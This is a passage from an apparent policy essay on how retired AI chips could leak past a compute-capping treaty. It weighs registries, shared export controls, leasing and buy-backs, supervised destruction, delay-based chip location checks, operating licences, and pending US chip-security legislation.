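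If nobody wants the server, the company needs permission to salvage or resell any component. That requirement would keep dead A100 boards away from repairers like those in Shenzhen. The company has to destroy the chips under supervision, by an approved method, and the technical body receives a certificate.

Under a capacity cap, the same rules could determine when an owner gets its allowance back. The company could switch on new B200s once it had the destruction certificate, or once Brazil's count had risen by eight A100s. Moving the server to a warehouse abroad would not free up any allowance.

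### Groups too small to monitor

The rules become much looser once the server reaches Brazil. Eight A100s are well below the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so the university can keep the server in its own building. If it later resells the server, Article V seems to require another 14 days' notice, since it covers any transfer of AI chips. But under the commentary on the draft, governments are expected only to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, not to register every chip. Three A100s equal 0.95 of an H100, so a dealer could sell the chips three at a time and stay below that threshold.

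An outsider's agent could collect chips from many such owners. Sixty-three owners with 16 A100s each would have about a thousand in total, enough to reach the draft's training limit in about three months. None of these chips would have to be registered, so inspectors checking the register would not notice they were gone. The draft forbids owners to split a large cluster to get below the size limit or to link small clusters together, but these rules would not bind the outsider, who has not signed the treaty.

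Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents partly because smaller groups of chips are hard to find. They think authorities could probably locate data centres with 10,000 chips easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Their timetable allows a day to start monitoring the largest clusters and two years to find those between 16 and 100 H100-equivalents.

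They also expect few loose chips to remain once the larger clusters are registered. That may be true when the treaty starts, but it would become less true as data centres sold old servers, because each eight-chip A100 server falls below the limit once it leaves the building.

The wording of the limit matters more for old chips than for new ones. A sister version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and sets its limit by speed alone, not memory. Under that version, one owner could keep 50 A100s unmonitored instead of 16. Scher and colleagues think the technical body could also lower the limit to 8 H100-equivalents. Registering every sale, however small, would address the problem more directly but bring many more sellers under the rules.

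### Registries and shared export controls

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a registry that follows each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Every chip would have a unique identifier, and makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. Belfield thinks governments could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, its manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Those six would account for many first sales, but used chips also pass through brokers, disposal firms and neoclouds. A registry for retired chips would therefore need reports from far more companies.

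Belfield would also make the latest recorded holder responsible for a missing chip. A reseller would therefore stay liable until the registry showed a new holder.

Companies would pay for the reporting, and governments for the database and the auditors. Auditors could check the records by sampling. If 1% of the chips recorded at a site were missing, an auditor who checked 300 of the recorded chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If only 16 out of 10,000 were missing, the chance would fall to about 38%. Sampling would catch a company that diverted chips in large numbers, but it could easily miss an employee who sold two servers. The registry would also fail if owners could write off working chips as scrap, so it needs something like the MIRI draft's destruction certificates.

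The United States could introduce a limited version without a treaty. CNAS (2025) recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security use its existing powers to require notice of every export, re-export and change of owner for controlled chips. That would help the bureau track chips that have left the country, but an American owner's first sale to a domestic broker might still go unrecorded.

Shared export controls would commit all the capped states to refuse the same sales to outsiders. Current US rules let a used A100 go to Switzerland without a licence, and they don't oblige China to stop Huawei's chips from leaving. A common list of controlled chips could cover both the A100 and Huawei's chips. Sellers would have to check their buyers and give up some sales, while customs officers could check declared shipments. Such a system is only as strict as its laxest member, because a broker can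 send chips to that country first and then to a buyer outside the agreement.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, combines the registry with shared controls. Members would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any state that did not meet the safeguards of a new international AI agency. Belfield argues the agreement could start with a small group of members, since the main companies in the supply chain are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

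The agreement would put pressure on states mainly by withholding new chips. Belfield argues that states can't usefully stockpile advanced chips because each generation soon goes out of date. But retired chips are already out of date. If the agreement covered only the most advanced chips, an A100 might drop out of its controls at about the age when owners start selling it. A fixed performance threshold, like the one in US export law, would avoid this.

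### Leasing, buy-back and destruction

An agreement could also require users to lease new chips instead of owning them. The maker or a finance company would keep ownership of each chip, take it back at the end of the lease, and either lease it to another party or destroy it. Users' rent would have to cover any resale value the lessor gave up. Inspectors could audit a few large lessors more easily than thousands of owners.

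Leasing fails if a customer refuses to return the chips or falsely reports them lost. It also returns the retired chips to the lessor, who would have the same reasons as any other owner to want to sell them abroad. And it can't cover the millions of chips that companies already own.

A government or manufacturer could offer to buy those chips back. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy chips from owners of small clusters, or subsidise electricity for owners who move their chips to a monitored facility. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price so that nobody repairs them and uses them elsewhere. In the United States, the Constitution would require a government that seized chips to compensate their owners.

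In the earlier illustration, a capped state retired 250,000 H100s a year. Buying them all back at late-2026 marketplace prices would cost between $4 billion and $6.8 billion a year. Manufacturers could recover the money through a surcharge on new chips, but each B200 replaces 2.3 H100s under a capacity cap, so the surcharge would be about $37,000 per B200, as much as the chip itself costs.

Used chips would probably become cheaper once owners could not sell them abroad, which would cut the cost of a buy-back. But owners would still be tempted to sell to smugglers if the official price were much lower than the price outside the agreement.

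Supervised destruction is the most certain method, because a shredded chip no longer works. Inspectors can match each chip's identifier to the register and watch the chip being shredded. An owner could still cheat by handing in a dead chip with a copied serial number and selling the working one, so inspectors would first have to read the identifier electronically or test the chip.

The owner bears most of the cost of destroying retired chips, because it loses their resale value. The company in the opening example had to remove 72,000 A100s to make room for 10,000 B200s. At marketplace prices, the A100s would be worth about $500 million to $680 million, while the B200s would cost about $370 million. A company that had to destroy the old chips would probably cancel the upgrade, so a destruction rule would reduce leakage partly by discouraging companies from retiring chips.

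### How a chip can prove where it is

Registers and certificates depend on people reporting honestly. A location check gets some of the same information from the chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip combines it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back an answer that only that chip could produce. The server times the round trip. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if it takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × t kilometres away.

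Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur and the server is in Singapore, about 300 kilometres away. If the chip's answer arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because even light would take 17 milliseconds to make the round trip. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't speed it up. A slow answer proves much less, since a busy network also causes delays. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that satellite positioning would not work as well because the signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

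Location checks distinguish distant countries better than neighbouring ones. Zurich is less than 50 kilometres from Germany. If Germany had accepted a cap and Switzerland had not, a check accurate to a few hundred kilometres could not show that a chip had crossed the border.

A retired chip in a storeroom is switched off, so it can't respond to checks. A chip that stops responding may be in storage, broken or being smuggled. Inspectors would have to count and seal stored chips, or require owners to produce any chip that hasn't responded within a set time.

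In September 2026 CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommended this combination of location checks and physical inspections as the most robust and feasible approach. It judged the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warned that the method's shortcomings had received too little attention. An earlier report, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That estimate presumably doesn't include paying for many inspectors.

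CSET also recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however many times the chip changes hands. That entity could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip's designer or a trusted third party. This suits used chips well, because a later owner would still face checks even if the first owner had failed to pass on the paperwork.

According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the main technical weakness of location checks is that someone could extract a chip's secret key. They could then put the key on an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would respond to the checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

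### Operating licences and chips already in use

A location check can reveal that a chip has moved, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. An operating licence would be an electronic permission, valid for perhaps three months at a time, and the chip would shut down or slow down if a regulator did not renew it. The regulator could stop renewing the licence when the owner retired the chip, so an outsider would have no reason to buy it.

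Scher and colleagues suggest a version in which several countries must approve each renewal. They also mention that American and Chinese officials could install switches in both countries' large clusters, so that either government could permanently shut off the other's chips. They offer both measures as options for parties worried that others might withdraw, and their draft requires neither.

Chips already in use were not built with such licences, but location checks are closer to working on them. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated the delay-based method on H100s. Older chips may be harder to protect. Nvidia told Reuters in December 2025 that its own location software would come first to Blackwell chips, which have better security features for proving a chip's identity than the H100 and A100 generations.

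Scher and colleagues point out that existing chips would need new firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, and that owners could decline to install it. They suggest bundling the new firmware with essential security fixes. An agreement could also require the update before a transfer is approved, although a determined buyer might find a way to remove it. Nvidia is unlikely to write new firmware for the V100 because it is already ending support for that chip.

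A stronger option, described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is to add a secure processor beside the AI chip to control what it may do, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. The paper estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Installing it would require opening every server, and the cost might not be justified for a chip worth a few thousand dollars.

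Scher and colleagues use an estimate that licences able to withstand a government's secret attempts to break them would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one to two years if authorities were already tracking the chips. Unless development starts soon, most of the chips due to reach the resale market around 2030 will have location checks at best.

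### Objections and the US bills

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks or something similar. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it required security mechanisms on advanced chips before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism on every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country.

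That wording would include used chips, so a German company could not ship old A100s to Malaysia without some way of verifying where they went. The bill also accepts periodic audits at the approved destination as an alternative to a mechanism inside the chip. Audits would help with chips too old for an update. Rehman objects that owners who know when an audit is coming can move chips beforehand. Inspectors could address this by arriving unannounced.

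Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by a group that campaigns for it, says the text cannot be read to require a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip. This mostly answers Nvidia's objection, since a location check can work without being able to turn a chip off. But it means the bill provides no basis for operating licences, which depend on being able to turn chips off.

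The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked about it. Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, can already indicate which country a customer's chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The claim that tracking is infeasible therefore looks weak, although catching a customer who is hiding chips is harder than reporting the location of a cooperative customer's chips.

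Nvidia also has a commercial reason to resist, because foreign customers may not want chips that report to an American agency. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. A compute agreement could give China the same access to the results as the United States, but Chinese officials would still have to trust American-designed hardware. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests rewarding manufacturers instead, by giving chips with security features easier access to allied and neutral markets. That might win over Nvidia, but the proposal excludes China.

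As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. In November it was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills, and that the full text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures have a good chance of becoming law.

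The AI Overwatch Act, the main bill of the three, would stop chipmakers from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Both this bill and the Chip Security Act cover chips that leave the United States or move between foreign owners, so an American company could still sell its old servers to a domestic broker without a location check.

### What a transfer ban would cost

Any of these methods would waste useful equipment if the chips had no permitted buyer. The 72,000 A100s in the opening example could run more than 900,000 AI agents at the speeds Cao and colleagues measured. Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips on a large scale, which would increase how long a state would need to build a dangerous system after breaking the agreement. They decided this was not clearly worth the loss, because they think inspectors can track chips and verify how owners use them.

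A ban would also give outsiders a reason to make their own chips. Belfield accepts this drawback but notes that export controls have already created the same incentive, and thinks a fully domestic supply chain is years if not decades away. The MIRI Technical Governance Team considers it virtually impossible for an outside country to make state-of-the-art chips if China, the United States and their close allies all belong to the agreement. If China stayed out, a ban would give outsiders more reason to buy from Huawei. Selling them used chips would give them less reason to do so, but would also give them the computing power the ban was meant to deny.

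The MIRI Technical Governance Team also expects outsiders' stocks to shrink as chips break down and become obsolete, but that depends on how well the ban works. If 9% of chips fail each year, an outsider that gets no replacements loses half its stock in a little over seven years. But in the earlier illustration, a 5% leak supplied outsiders with 12,500 H100s a year, enough to replace the yearly failures in a stock of about 139,000.

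A ban would hurt poorer countries most if they stayed outside the agreement, because used chips may be the only ones they can afford. Belfield expects critics to say that the Secure Chips Agreement unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a technology and those that are not, as they have said of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Joining may not be easy either, since small countries have less money to pay for monitoring.

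The draft by Scher and colleagues treats access to chips as a reward for joining. Members can own and buy chips under supervision, and transfers between members are approved by default. The MIRI Technical Governance Team would add access to the coalition's computing clusters, as well as technical assistance and help with costs for poorer members. Under the draft, the members of the executive council, initially the United States and China, would pay the regular budget, whereas the sister version would charge every member on a scale based on the one the United Nations uses.

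Under such an agreement, an American company could sell its old A100s to a poorer member instead of shredding them, much as richer NATO members passed their tanks to poorer ones. If the agreement capped capacity, the recipient would need room within its limit or would have to give up an equal amount of older computing power.

A country could also join, collect chips and then leave. The draft requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or permanently disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions. The requirement would not cover smaller groups of chips, so a country that had spread its imported A100s among universities and small firms could keep them all.
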